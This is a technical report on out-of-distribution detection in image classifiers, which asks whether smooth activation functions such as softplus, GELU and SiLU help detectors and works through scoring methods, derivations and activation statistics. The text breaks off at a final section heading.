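# Smoothed activation functions and the detection of out-of-distribution inputs

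## Hidden activations and how out-of-distribution inputs are scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of determining, while a trained model is in use, whether an input resembles its training data. An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. In most of the research, an OOD input is a picture of something for which the classifier has no class. The classifier picks one of its classes anyway, sometimes with high confidence. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) give the example of a crab classified as "clapping".

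Most detectors use numbers that the classifier already computes while producing its answer. Those numbers depend on the network's activation function, a short formula that every hidden unit applies to its input. The usual formula, ReLU, has a sharp corner at zero. Softplus, GELU and SiLU are smooth alternatives, and a few researchers have proposed that a smooth function makes unfamiliar images easier to detect. Direct tests are scarce, and nearly all use image classifiers.

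### From pixels to class scores

ResNet-50 is a 50-layer network that researchers often use as a test model. Its training set, ImageNet-1K, holds about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Each unit in the network computes a weighted sum of values from the layer below and adds a constant to get its pre-activation, z. The unit then outputs its activation, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), so a pre-activation of 2.1 stays 2.1 and one of −1.3 becomes 0.

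ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same weights at every position in the image. Each set of weights produces a grid of activations called a feature map. The last convolutional stage outputs 2,048 feature maps, each 7 positions high and 7 wide. Global average pooling replaces each map with its mean. The resulting 2,048 numbers are the activations of the penultimate layer, which is the last hidden layer.

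Pooling discards information about how activations vary within a map. A map with an activation of 5 at four positions and 0 at the other 45 has a mean of 20/49, or about 0.41, and so does a map with that value at every position. In *DAVIS*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) argue that the peak and spread of each map help to identify OOD images, and that detectors lose both by starting from the pooled values. In ResNet-50, each penultimate activation is the average of 49 values after ReLU has set any negative ones to zero. It is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when none of the 49 pre-activations is positive.

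A final linear layer turns the penultimate activations into one score per class, called a logit. Each logit is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, with separate weights for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Because the layer maps 2,048 activations to only 1,000 logits, the activations can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without altering any logit. A detector that uses only the logits cannot detect changes in these directions.

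*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) lists ten of the most accurate ImageNet models, eight of which use GELU or SiLU and can have negative penultimate activations. Some detection methods assume that these activations are never negative, and they can fail badly on such models.

### A score and a threshold

A detector assigns each image x a score S(x) and accepts the image as ID if the score reaches a threshold. In this report, high scores mean ID. Some papers reverse the sign, which makes no substantive difference. Whether an image is OOD depends on its class. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, treats a blurred dog as ID as long as the classifier has a class for dogs.

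Papers on OOD detection commonly report AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so random guessing gives 50%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

Suppose twenty ID images score 4 and every whole number from 6 to 24, while five OOD images score 2.5, 5.5, 6.5, 9.5 and 12.5. There are 100 ways to pair an ID image with an OOD image. The ID image scores higher in 84 of them (20 + 19 + 18 + 15 + 12), so AUROC is 84%. The highest threshold that accepts nineteen of the twenty ID images is 6. Three of the five OOD images score above that, so FPR95 is 60%.

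If the ID image that scored 6 scored 3 instead, AUROC would slip to 83%. But the threshold would have to drop to 4 to keep nineteen ID images, so a fourth OOD image would pass and FPR95 would rise to 80%. FPR95 depends on the few ID images with the lowest scores, so a change to a network can alter it a great deal while barely changing AUROC.

FPR95 values from different papers are not always comparable, because papers differ in which class they treat as positive. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images rejected when the threshold catches 95% of the OOD images. In the first version of the example, that makes FPR95 40% instead of 60%. AUROC is the same under either convention.

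Both measures depend only on the order of the scores. If a new activation function adds 3 to the score of every image, neither measure changes. Smoothing helps only if it changes the scores of ID and OOD images by different amounts, in a way that separates the two groups better.

### Scores that start from the logits

Maximum softmax probability, the oldest of the common baselines, is the probability of the most likely class. Maximum logit is the largest logit, before softmax. The energy score is the log of the sum of the exponentiated logits, and is usually close to the largest logit.

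These three can disagree because softmax discards the overall level of the logits. With three classes and logits of 10, 2 and 0, the top probability is 0.9996. Subtracting 5 from each logit leaves that probability unchanged but lowers the energy score from about 10 to about 5. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) compares an ID image with an OOD picture of a house number. Their softmax confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, while their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

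KL-matching also uses the softmax probabilities. It averages them over the training images of each class to get a typical profile for that class. A new image's score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between its probabilities and the closest profile, and a small score means the image is ID.

### Scores that start from the activations

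The Mahalanobis score models each class's penultimate activations as a cluster around their mean. It measures the distance from a new image's activations to the nearest class mean, scaling each direction by how much the training activations vary along it. Nearest-neighbour scores instead use the distance to the closest stored activation vectors from the training set.

The residual score is based on the observation that ID activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions. Wang and colleagues find those directions from the training set, using 1,000 of them for a network with 2,048 penultimate units. The residual is the length of the part of a new activation vector that lies outside these directions. Their method, ViM (virtual-logit matching), combines the residual with the logits. Its score ranks inputs in the same order as the energy score minus a constant times the residual. They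 choose the constant so that the scaled residual, averaged over training images, equals the average largest logit.

GradNorm looks at first like something different, since it is the size of a gradient. It compares the softmax output with a uniform distribution over the classes, again by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and asks how strongly that divergence would respond to small changes in the last layer's weights. By default, *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) adds up the absolute values of the gradient. A little calculus splits the result into two factors:

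GradNorm = (sum of the absolute penultimate activations) × (sum over the C classes of |p_c − 1/C|)

where p_c is the softmax probability of class c. The score is high when the activations are large and the prediction is confident.

ReAct, which appears in the same experiments, modifies activations before scoring and is not itself a score. It caps every penultimate-layer activation at a fixed maximum and then usually computes the energy score.

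A score's baseline performance can vary widely with the test data. Wang and colleagues tested BiT, a large convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, against photographs of textures, where the residual reached an AUROC of 97.66% and energy reached 81.09%. Against photographs of plants and animals, energy did better, with 84.47% to the residual's 76.76%. GradNorm varied even more in tests by Zhang and colleagues, from 90.25% on the easier ImageNet sets to 57.55% on the corresponding sets for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. An improvement to GradNorm may therefore start from a very low baseline.

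A new activation function can affect each of these scores differently. Suppose, as a crude example, that it raises all 2,048 penultimate activations by 0.01. The first factor of GradNorm then grows by about 20. Each logit changes by 0.01 times the sum of its class's weights, which can be positive for one class and negative for another, so the energy score might rise or fall. The Mahalanobis distance stays the same if the class means are recomputed from the shifted activations, but every distance will be wrong if the means still come from the old network. Real activation functions shift different units by different amounts, and the earlier layers change too, so the effect on any one score is hard to predict.

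### Near and far test sets

Researchers usually take one dataset as ID and several others as OOD, after removing the classes that overlap. They call an OOD set "near" if it resembles the ID data and "far" if it does not. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, near-OOD images differ from the ID data only in what they show, while far-OOD images also differ visibly in kind. Zhang and colleagues use these groups:

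| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet contain small pictures of objects, much like CIFAR-10. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains digits from house fronts, and Places365 contains scenes. SSB-hard contains 980 further categories from a larger version of ImageNet, and NINCO is a hand-picked set of 5,879 images. iNaturalist contains photographs of species, and OpenImage-O contains 17,632 varied pictures from Flickr that human labellers checked one by one.

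For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues sorted the out-of-distribution sets into near and far by how well existing detectors did on them rather than by meaning, because it is hard to say what is semantically close to a thousand diverse classes. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) keeps these splits, whereas the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) counts iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) measures distances between datasets with a separate image model and adds a middle group, which includes SVHN for the CIFAR datasets.

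Out-of-distribution sets labeled "near" are not always harder to detect than those labeled "far". In the OpenOOD v1.5 tests with ImageNet as the in-distribution data, the energy score had an AUROC of 75.89% on the near sets and 89.47% on the far sets. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, its AUROC was slightly lower on the far sets (79.77%) than on the near sets (80.91%).

Many ImageNet experiments use an older selection of datasets that includes the scene datasets Places and SUN, as well as ImageNet-O. All three have known problems. Wang and colleagues report that a large portion of the Places and SUN images are indistinguishable from ID images, so a detector is penalized for accepting images it should accept. The 2,000 images in ImageNet-O were chosen because they fooled an existing detector, maximum softmax probability on a ResNet-50. This biases the set against detectors of the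 same type. On BiT, for example, maximum softmax probability reaches only 57.12% on ImageNet-O.

### Replacing the function or training with it

One of the two ways to give a network a smooth activation function is post-hoc replacement, which changes the activation function of a trained ReLU network and keeps every weight. Ji, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection through Data Purification and Dynamic Activation Function Design*, did this with softplus in two pre-trained ImageNet classifiers, BiT and VGG. Because the two versions of each network share all their weights, any difference in AUROC comes from the new function.

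Replacing ReLU in a trained network gives later layers inputs that their weights were not trained on. The resulting errors can build up over dozens of layers and may also reduce classification accuracy, so detection results are incomplete without the accuracy on ID images. Most post-hoc detection methods avoid this risk. Energy and ViM leave the network unchanged, and ReAct changes only the last hidden layer.

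Replacing ReLU with softplus also requires choosing β, which controls how closely the curve follows ReLU. Zhang and colleagues warn against choosing such settings on the OOD images used for testing, a common practice that makes results look better than they are. In their benchmark, they reserve separate OOD images for choosing settings.

The alternative is to train a network with the smooth function from the start. The weights then adapt to the function, which removes the mismatch, but the comparison with ReLU becomes noisier because separate training runs end with different weights. Zhang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network three times with identical settings. On the far-OOD sets, AUROC had a standard deviation across the runs of 0.92 points for energy and 3.22 points for GradNorm. A gain of one or two points from a single pair of networks could easily be due to chance. Comparisons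 between published models are even weaker evidence, because a ConvNeXt with GELU differs from a ResNet with ReLU in much more than its activation function.

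## What an expected activation is, and how it differs from GELU and SiLU

Softplus is the average output of a ReLU unit when random noise is added to its pre-activation. Ji and colleagues base their case for softplus on this fact. They describe replacing ReLU with softplus as a way to average a network's activations over a neighbourhood of the input, so that a detector depends less on the peculiarities of one image. However, the fact holds for a single unit and does not carry over to a deep network. GELU and SiLU look much like softplus on a graph and also come from averaging, but they average a different quantity.

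### Averaging ReLU over random shifts

Take a unit with pre-activation z, and let ε be a random number with mean zero. The unit's expected ReLU is

g(z) = E[ReLU(z − ε)]

where E stands for the average over ε. Suppose that ε is 1 or −1 with equal probability. At z = 3 the unit outputs 2 or 4, and the average is 3, the same as ReLU(3). At z = 0.5 it outputs 0 or 1.5, which averages to 0.75 where plain ReLU gives 0.5. At z = −0.5 it outputs 0 or 0.5, which averages to 0.25 where plain ReLU gives 0. Averaging makes a difference only when the noise can carry the pre-activation across zero. The difference is always upward, because ReLU cuts off the low outcomes and keeps the high ones.

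To get softplus, let ε follow a logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the Gaussian. Its density is

p(ε) = β / (e^(βε/2) + e^(−βε/2))²

and its standard deviation is π/(β√3), or about 1.81/β, so a larger β means less noise. Written as an integral over all values of ε, the average is

g(z) = ∫ p(ε) ReLU(z − ε) dε

Now differentiate with respect to z under the integral sign. The slope of ReLU is 1 when its argument is positive and 0 when it is negative, so only values of ε below z contribute:

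g′(z) = ∫ p(ε) dε, taken from −∞ to z

This is the cumulative distribution function of the noise, F(z), which is the probability that ε is at most z. For the logistic density it works out to

F(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βz))

Integrating once more gives (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)) plus a constant. When z is very negative, the noise almost never lifts the unit above zero, so g(z) must approach 0 and the constant must be 0. The result is softplus:

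g(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz))

Softplus exceeds ReLU by (1/β) log(1 + e^(−β|z|)). The difference is largest at z = 0, where it equals 0.693/β, and it shrinks quickly as z moves away from zero in either direction. A softplus unit with input zero outputs 0.693 if β is 1 and 0.069 if β is 10.

The differentiation step works for other kinds of noise too. *Convex Potential Flows* (2020) proves that for any mean-zero noise with a density, the average is convex, never falls below ReLU, approaches ReLU at both extremes and has F as its slope. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives

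g(z) = zΦ(z/σ) + σφ(z/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. Differentiating this formula produces two terms in φ that cancel, which leaves the slope Φ(z/σ), as it should. The same expression appears in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026), which calculates how errors in a network's input affect its output.

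### GELU and SiLU average a gate

GELU(z) is zΦ(z), and SiLU(z) is z/(1 + e^(−z)). Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced GELU in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) as the average result of a random mask that multiplies z by 1 with probability Φ(z) and by 0 otherwise.

*A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (Rossi, 2026) describes the mask as a gate with a random threshold T. The gate outputs z if T is at most z, and 0 otherwise. Its average output is zF(z), where F is now the cumulative distribution function of T. A standard normal threshold gives GELU, a logistic threshold gives SiLU, and a threshold fixed at zero gives ReLU.

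Expected ReLU is the average of ReLU(z − T) over T. Like the gate, ReLU(z − T) outputs zero unless T is below z, but it then outputs the excess z − T, while the gate outputs z. For example, let T be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let z = −0.5. Both functions output zero when T is 1. When T is −1, the gate outputs −0.5 and ReLU(z − T) outputs 0.5. The gate's average is therefore −0.25, and expected ReLU is +0.25.

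In general, expected ReLU equals zF(z) minus the average of T over the cases in which the gate opens, counting the other cases as zero. For standard normal noise this correction comes to φ(z), so

expected ReLU(z) = GELU(z) + φ(z)

With logistic noise and β = 1, softplus stands in the same relation to SiLU, and the difference between them at zero is 0.693.

The correction changes the shape of the curve. Expected ReLU has slope F(z), so the function is positive and increasing everywhere when the noise is Gaussian or logistic. GELU and SiLU dip below zero because a gate with a two-sided threshold lets some negative values through. The slope of GELU is Φ(z) + zφ(z), which is negative to the left of about z = −0.75. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), a study of how to read a language model's internal units, puts the minimum near z = −0.7517. GELU's minimum value is about −0.17, and SiLU's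 is about −0.28, near z = −1.28.

Because of the dip, two different pre-activations can produce the same GELU activation. For example, −0.25 and −1.5 both give about −0.10. With softplus, each activation comes from exactly one pre-activation.

| z | ReLU | Softplus (β = 1) | Gaussian expected ReLU (σ = 1) | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.0004 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.313 | 0.083 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
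| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.399 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.313 | 1.083 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.049 | 3.0004 | 2.996 | 2.858 |

Softplus and Gaussian expected ReLU lie above ReLU at every z, while GELU and SiLU lie below it everywhere except at zero, where they meet it. Replacing ReLU with softplus therefore raises a unit's output for a given pre-activation, whereas GELU lowers it. Because these changes go in opposite directions, an experiment with GELU is poor evidence about softplus, even though both are smooth versions of ReLU. The gap between the softplus and Gaussian expected ReLU columns in the table mostly reflects the amount of noise, since logistic noise with β = 1 has a standard deviation of 1.81 and the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 1. With β at about 1.74, softplus and Gaussian expected ReLU would be equal at z = 0.

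Rossi also explains why an activation function might do better without the correction. With it, a unit whose pre-activation is zero outputs 0.399. Subtracting 0.399 everywhere makes that output 0, but strongly negative pre-activations then give −0.399 instead of 0, and no constant fixes both. Rossi trained networks with the shifted correction added to GELU at the start and phased out by the end of training. They did worse than plain GELU networks in all five experiments, two with image classifiers and three with small language models. On CIFAR-100, for example, one classifier's accuracy was 49.0% with the correction and 50.9% without it. None of the experiments tested OOD detection.

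Many current classifiers already use GELU, and averaging over noise gives yet another function for them. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) derives it for Gaussian noise:

E[GELU(z − ε)] = zΦ(z/s) + (σ²/s)φ(z/s), with s = √(1 + σ²)

For σ = 1 and z = 0, this formula gives 0.282, while GELU(0) is 0. To apply the expected-activation idea to a GELU network, a researcher would need to replace GELU with this formula, not with softplus.

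### From explanation maps to OOD detection

Softplus is much older than its use in detection. *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026) credits Chen and Mangasarian with developing it in 1995 as a smooth approximation to ReLU. Researchers studying explanation maps later connected softplus with noisy inputs. These maps are heat maps of how much each pixel matters to a classifier's decision, and the simplest kind is the gradient of the winning class's score with respect to the pixels.

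Gradient maps of ReLU networks tend to look grainy. *SmoothGrad* (2017) introduced a method of the same name that reduces the graininess by averaging the maps from many copies of the image, each with random noise added. The paper attributes the graininess to rapid fluctuations in the gradient, but says this explanation needs more evidence. It also suggests looking for more direct ways to make class scores smooth.

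Replacing ReLU with softplus is one such way. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) did this to address a security problem in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. They showed that barely visible changes to a photograph can turn a network's explanation map into nearly any chosen picture while leaving the network's output almost the same. For example, a photograph of a dog could produce the map of a cat. They attributed this to the sharp bends that ReLU puts into the network's output, and proved that in a softplus network the map can change by at most an amount proportional to β.

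To fix this, Dombrowski and colleagues computed the map on a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU, using a β of around 1. The copy needs one forward and one backward pass per image, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 noisy samples. The two methods produce similar-looking maps, and they offered a theorem to explain why, using the logistic density given above.

Five years later, Ji and colleagues used the same density and differentiation step to justify softplus for OOD detection. They cite neither the 2019 paper nor *SmoothGrad*, and the calculation is short enough that they may well have found it on their own.

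The 2019 work used the softplus copy only to draw the map and still classified with the original ReLU network, so errors in the copy's class scores did little harm. Ji and colleagues compute their detection scores from the copy, so such errors matter more.

Even for explanations, later researchers moved away from altering a finished network. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks with softplus from the start. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, did the same with a Gaussian-smoothed ReLU. They found that smoother functions gave less grainy maps, but warn that a map taken from a smoothed stand-in can misrepresent the original network, a discrepancy they call the "explanation gap". A detection score from a softplus copy may likewise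 misrepresent the original network.

### The neighbourhood of an input

In their formula, Ji and colleagues add noise to the argument of ReLU, which is one unit's pre-activation. But they explain it as averaging a test sample over its neighbourhood, which would mean adding noise to the image. They use x for both, so the difference is easy to miss.

The 2019 theorem connects the two kinds of noise for a network with a single unit, whose output is ReLU(w·x), where x is the image and w is the list of weights. It states that if we add independent logistic noise with sharpness β to every pixel, the average gradient equals the gradient of a softplus unit with sharpness β/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The noise affects the unit only through the weighted sum of the noise, w·ε, whose standard deviation is ‖w‖ times that of the noise on one pixel.

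The proof wrongly treats w·ε as logistic. A weighted sum of several independent logistic variables is not logistic, so the theorem is exact only for a unit with one nonzero weight. The error hardly matters in practice. If a unit has many weights of similar size, the sum is close to Gaussian, and the average output at w·x = 0 is 0.724‖w‖/β, compared with 0.693‖w‖/β under the theorem. If the pixel noise is Gaussian instead of logistic, the result is exact when softplus is replaced by the expected ReLU under Gaussian noise.

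A larger problem is that the implied pixel noise depends on the weights. Post-hoc replacement normally gives every unit the same β. By the theorem, a first-layer softplus unit then averages over pixel noise with a standard deviation of about 1.81/(β‖w‖). With β = 1, that is 3.6 for a unit whose ‖w‖ is 0.5 and 0.9 for a unit whose ‖w‖ is 2, so no single distribution of noisy images corresponds to the whole layer. Giving each unit its own β, in proportion to 1/‖w‖, would solve this for the first layer.

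As Dombrowski and colleagues stress, the theorem covers only one layer. It does not extend to the layers above because the average output of a nonlinear unit generally differs from its output at the average input. For deeper networks, they observe only that the two methods give visually similar maps.

### A two-layer example

Consider a network with one input x and two hidden units that output ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Those outputs add up to |x|. A unit in the next layer subtracts both from 1 and applies ReLU, so the network computes

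f(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x))

The output is 1 at x = 0, falls linearly to 0 at x = 1 and x = −1, and stays at 0 beyond. Both first-layer weights have size 1, so the theorem is exact for the hidden units and there is no mismatch in neighbourhood sizes.

Now add logistic noise with β = 1 to the input and average the output. This particular f can also be written as ReLU(x + 1) − 2ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1). Each term is a ReLU of the input plus a constant, so its average is a softplus, and the exact average at x = 0 is

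softplus(1) − 2 softplus(0) + softplus(−1) = 1.313 − 1.386 + 0.313 = 0.240

With post-hoc replacement, each hidden unit outputs softplus(0) = 0.693, so the next unit's pre-activation is 1 − 1.386 = −0.386. Its output is softplus(−0.386) = 0.519, more than twice the true average. Keeping ReLU in the second layer does not help, because the output is then ReLU(−0.386) = 0.

Some of the noisy inputs fall within 1 of zero and produce a positive output, while the rest produce 0. Averaging the hidden units first replaces all these cases with a single average distance of 1.386, at which a ReLU unit outputs 0. Softplus in the second layer then adds new noise, whose size is unrelated to how much the original noise moves that unit.

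| Method | Output at x = 0 | Output at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original ReLU network | 1 | 0 |
| Average over noisy inputs | 0.240 | 0.048 |
| Softplus in both layers | 0.519 | 0.116 |

The error can even change which of two inputs scores higher, and AUROC depends only on this ordering. Suppose a direct connection from input to output adds 0.1x to the result. Neither method alters this term, since the noise has mean zero. The average over noisy inputs is then 0.240 at x = 0 and 0.348 at x = 3, while the softplus network gives 0.519 and 0.416, which reverses the order.

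The discrepancy disappears with less noise. At β = 10, both methods give 0.861 at x = 0, because the noise is almost never large enough to push the second-layer unit below zero. So the neighbourhood description can be a fair approximation when β is large, but softplus is then close to ReLU, which leaves less smoothing to help a detector. A real classifier also has so many units that some will be close to zero for almost any image.

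### What it takes to average a whole network

Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) prove in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* that, for a network of any depth, SmoothGrad with Gaussian noise gives the gradient of a smoothed function, which is the network's output averaged over noisy copies of the input. Swapping the activation function inside the network does not generally produce this true neighbourhood average.

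The direct way to compute a network's average output under Gaussian noise is to run it on many noisy copies of the input and average the results. *Deterministic Gaussian Averaged Neural Networks* (2020) avoids the repeated runs by training a new network to approximate the average. The new network learns to match the old one's predictions under a penalty on large gradients, and the procedure then repeats with the new network in place of the old one.

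A layer-by-layer calculation has to track covariances as well as means. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 is added to a unit's pre-activation of 0, the unit's output has a mean of 0.399 and a standard deviation of 0.584. The next layer's response depends on that spread and on whether neighbouring units vary together, as they will when they receive input from the same noisy pixels. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (2026) gives formulas for carrying both means and covariances forward, whereas the softplus swap carries only the means.

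In a standard classifier, swapping ReLU for softplus computes an exact average only at the last ReLU. Only linear operations, pooling and the final layer, come between that ReLU and the logits, and averaging before a linear operation gives the same result as averaging after it. If softplus replaces ReLU only there, the logits are exactly the average logits under logistic noise on the last pre-activations. This is still noise on internal features, and it need not correspond to any set of similar images.

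Ji and colleagues did not test an average over noisy images, so the AUROC improvements they report for most scores are not evidence that neighbourhood averaging works. These improvements could equally come from softplus raising activations, most of all in units near zero.

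## Skewness and dispersion of activations on familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Whether raising near-zero activations helps a detector depends on how the original activations of ID and OOD images differ. According to a well-known account behind the ReAct method, OOD activations are more dispersed and more right-skewed than ID activations. This account comes mainly from measurements on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and measurements on other networks partly contradict it. Some of the results only appear to conflict, because researchers compute skewness and dispersion over different sets of numbers.

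### Four ways to measure spread and skewness

For n numbers x₁, …, xₙ with mean m and standard deviation s, the skewness is

(1/n) Σ ((xᵢ − m)/s)³

It is positive when the longer tail is on the right. Doubling every number doubles s but leaves the skewness unchanged.

*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) averages each unit's activation over a whole dataset and then compares these means across units. A ResNet-50 gives 2,048 such means for each dataset.

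A second approach looks at one unit at a time. Gao, He and colleagues (2025), in *TSRE*, average the activation of unit k over the training images of each class c, which gives a class average h_k^c. Their skewness for the unit is

S_k = (1/C) Σ_c ((h_k^c − μ_k)/σ_k)³

where C is the number of classes, and μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's class averages. OOD images belong to none of these classes, so S_k describes the ID data only.

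Hassan and colleagues measure spread across image positions before pooling, by computing the mean, standard deviation and maximum of each feature map for each image. The two maps in the earlier pooling example have the same mean, 0.41, but differ in standard deviation and maximum. The map with four active positions has a standard deviation of 1.37 and a maximum of 5, while the flat map has a standard deviation of 0 and a maximum of 0.41.

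Guglielmo and Masana sort each image's activations by size. Averaging the values at each rank over many images gives a profile of how unequal the activations within an image are. Sorting discards the information about which units had high activations.

### A small example

Suppose a network has four penultimate units, and a researcher records their activations on three ID and three OOD images.

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
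|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ID 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| ID 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| OOD 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OOD 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OOD 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The unit means are 2, 2, 2 and 0 on the ID images, with a standard deviation of 0.87 and a skewness of −1.15. On the OOD images they are 4, 1, 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 1.50 and a skewness of 0.89. The unit means are therefore more dispersed and more skewed to the right on the OOD images.

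Within single images, the comparison is reversed. Each ID image has sorted activations of 0, 0, 0 and 6, with a standard deviation of 2.60 and a skewness of 1.15. Each OOD image has 0, 1, 1 and 4, again with a standard deviation of 1.50 and a skewness of 0.89.

The two measures disagree because each ID image activates a different unit, and averaging over images hides this. The twelve ID activations have a variance of 6.75, of which only 0.75 comes from differences between the unit means and the other 6 comes from changes within units from image to image. On the OOD images, all of the variance (2.25) comes from differences between the unit means. If each ID image stands for the average of its class, S_k is 0.71 for each of the first three units and undefined for the fourth, which never varies.

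Skewness and dispersion are also linked. For non-negative numbers that are not all equal, the skewness is at least v − 1/v, where v is the standard deviation divided by the mean. This bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The ID images in the example meet it exactly, with v equal to 1.73 and a skewness of 1.73 − 0.58 = 1.15. The bound is positive whenever the standard deviation exceeds the mean, so the numbers must then be skewed to the right. ReLU activations are never negative, so their right skew may be a by-product of their spread and not a separate clue.

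### Unit means on an ImageNet ResNet-50

Sun and colleagues plotted the mean and standard deviation of each penultimate unit's activation on ImageNet and iNaturalist. On ImageNet, both were nearly constant across units. On iNaturalist, the unit means varied much more, with sharp peaks at some units. Histograms of the unit means for iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures always had a heavier tail to the right of the median than to the left. Images of pure Gaussian noise gave a similar pattern. The contrast was weaker in earlier layers, which Sun and colleagues attribute to these layers responding to simple visual features that ID and OOD images share.

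Individual ID activations can be skewed to the right even though the ID means are nearly constant. Sun and colleagues computed percentiles of the ID activations to choose a cap for their method. About 65% lay below 0.50 and 90% below 1.00, but 1% were above 2.25. Since none can be below zero, the long tail is on the right. In *Exploiting Discrepancy in Feature Statistic for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2024) plotted the values entering ReLU at a randomly selected unit of a ResNet-50. The histograms were skewed to the right on both ImageNet and iNaturalist. One unit is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that only OOD images produce right skew.

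The OOD means may also be uneven because the OOD test sets are much narrower than ImageNet. The iNaturalist set used here covers about a hundred species, nearly all of them plants, and the SUN and Places sets consist largely of outdoor scenery. Similar images tend to activate the same units, whether or not the network has learned their class. In the example above, the first ID image alone has unit means of 6, 0, 0 and 0, which are more dispersed than the OOD means. Comparing iNaturalist with an equally narrow selection of ImageNet classes would show how much of the dispersion comes from unfamiliarity.

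### Batch normalization as a cause

Sun and colleagues trace the uneven means to batch normalization (BatchNorm), which rescales values inside the network. During training, the network stores the mean m and standard deviation s of each value z over the training data. In use, it replaces z with

a(z − m)/s + b

where a and b are learned constants. (A tiny number added to the variance to avoid division by zero is left out here.)

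Normalization turns a unit's value x into b + a(x − m)/s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of x on the training data. The result averages b on ID data, but if x has mean m′ on OOD data, it averages b + a(m′ − m)/s. With a = 1, b = 0, m = 2 and s = 0.5, an OOD mean of 3 becomes 2 after normalization. If x hardly varied in training and s is 0.1, the same OOD mean becomes 10. The size and direction of this error differ from unit to unit, so means that were similar across units on ID data become uneven on OOD data.

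Sun and colleagues do not establish what causes the right skew. ReLU probably contributes, because it lets upward errors through but cuts off downward ones at zero.

To test the explanation, they recomputed m and s on batches of OOD images and used the new values when processing those images. The unit means for iNaturalist became nearly constant. The AUROC of the energy score rose sharply on all four test sets:

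| OOD set | Training statistics | OOD statistics |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 89.95% | 99.59% |
| SUN | 85.89% | 99.09% |
| Places | 82.86% | 98.32% |
| Textures | 85.99% | 91.43% |

(The original table appears to have the headings for SUN and Places the wrong way round; the labels here match the paper's main results.)

The unit means unsurprisingly level out, because subtracting a batch's own mean from each value removes this unevenness. The rise in AUROC is more informative, but it does not show that dispersion across penultimate units was the problem. The new statistics alter every normalized layer, and the network also processes the OOD images differently from the ID images, which could by itself help to separate the scores. No deployed detector could choose its statistics this way, because it would need to know in advance which images are OOD. Sun and colleagues therefore treat the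 result as an upper bound on what their own method could achieve.

Stored statistics cannot be the whole explanation either. Sun and colleagues also examined networks with GroupNorm, which computes its statistics afresh from each input, and WeightNorm, which rescales weights instead of activations. Neither method relies on stored activation statistics, but both networks had more erratic unit activations on OOD images. Sun and colleagues suggest that any network adapts to its ID data in training and responds abnormally to other data. This explanation is plausible but too general to test.

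The effect may be weaker with GroupNorm. Capping high activations, which should help most when some are abnormally high, raised the average AUROC by 6.8 points with BatchNorm and 6.1 with WeightNorm, but by only 2.1 with GroupNorm.

### The mean activation of one image

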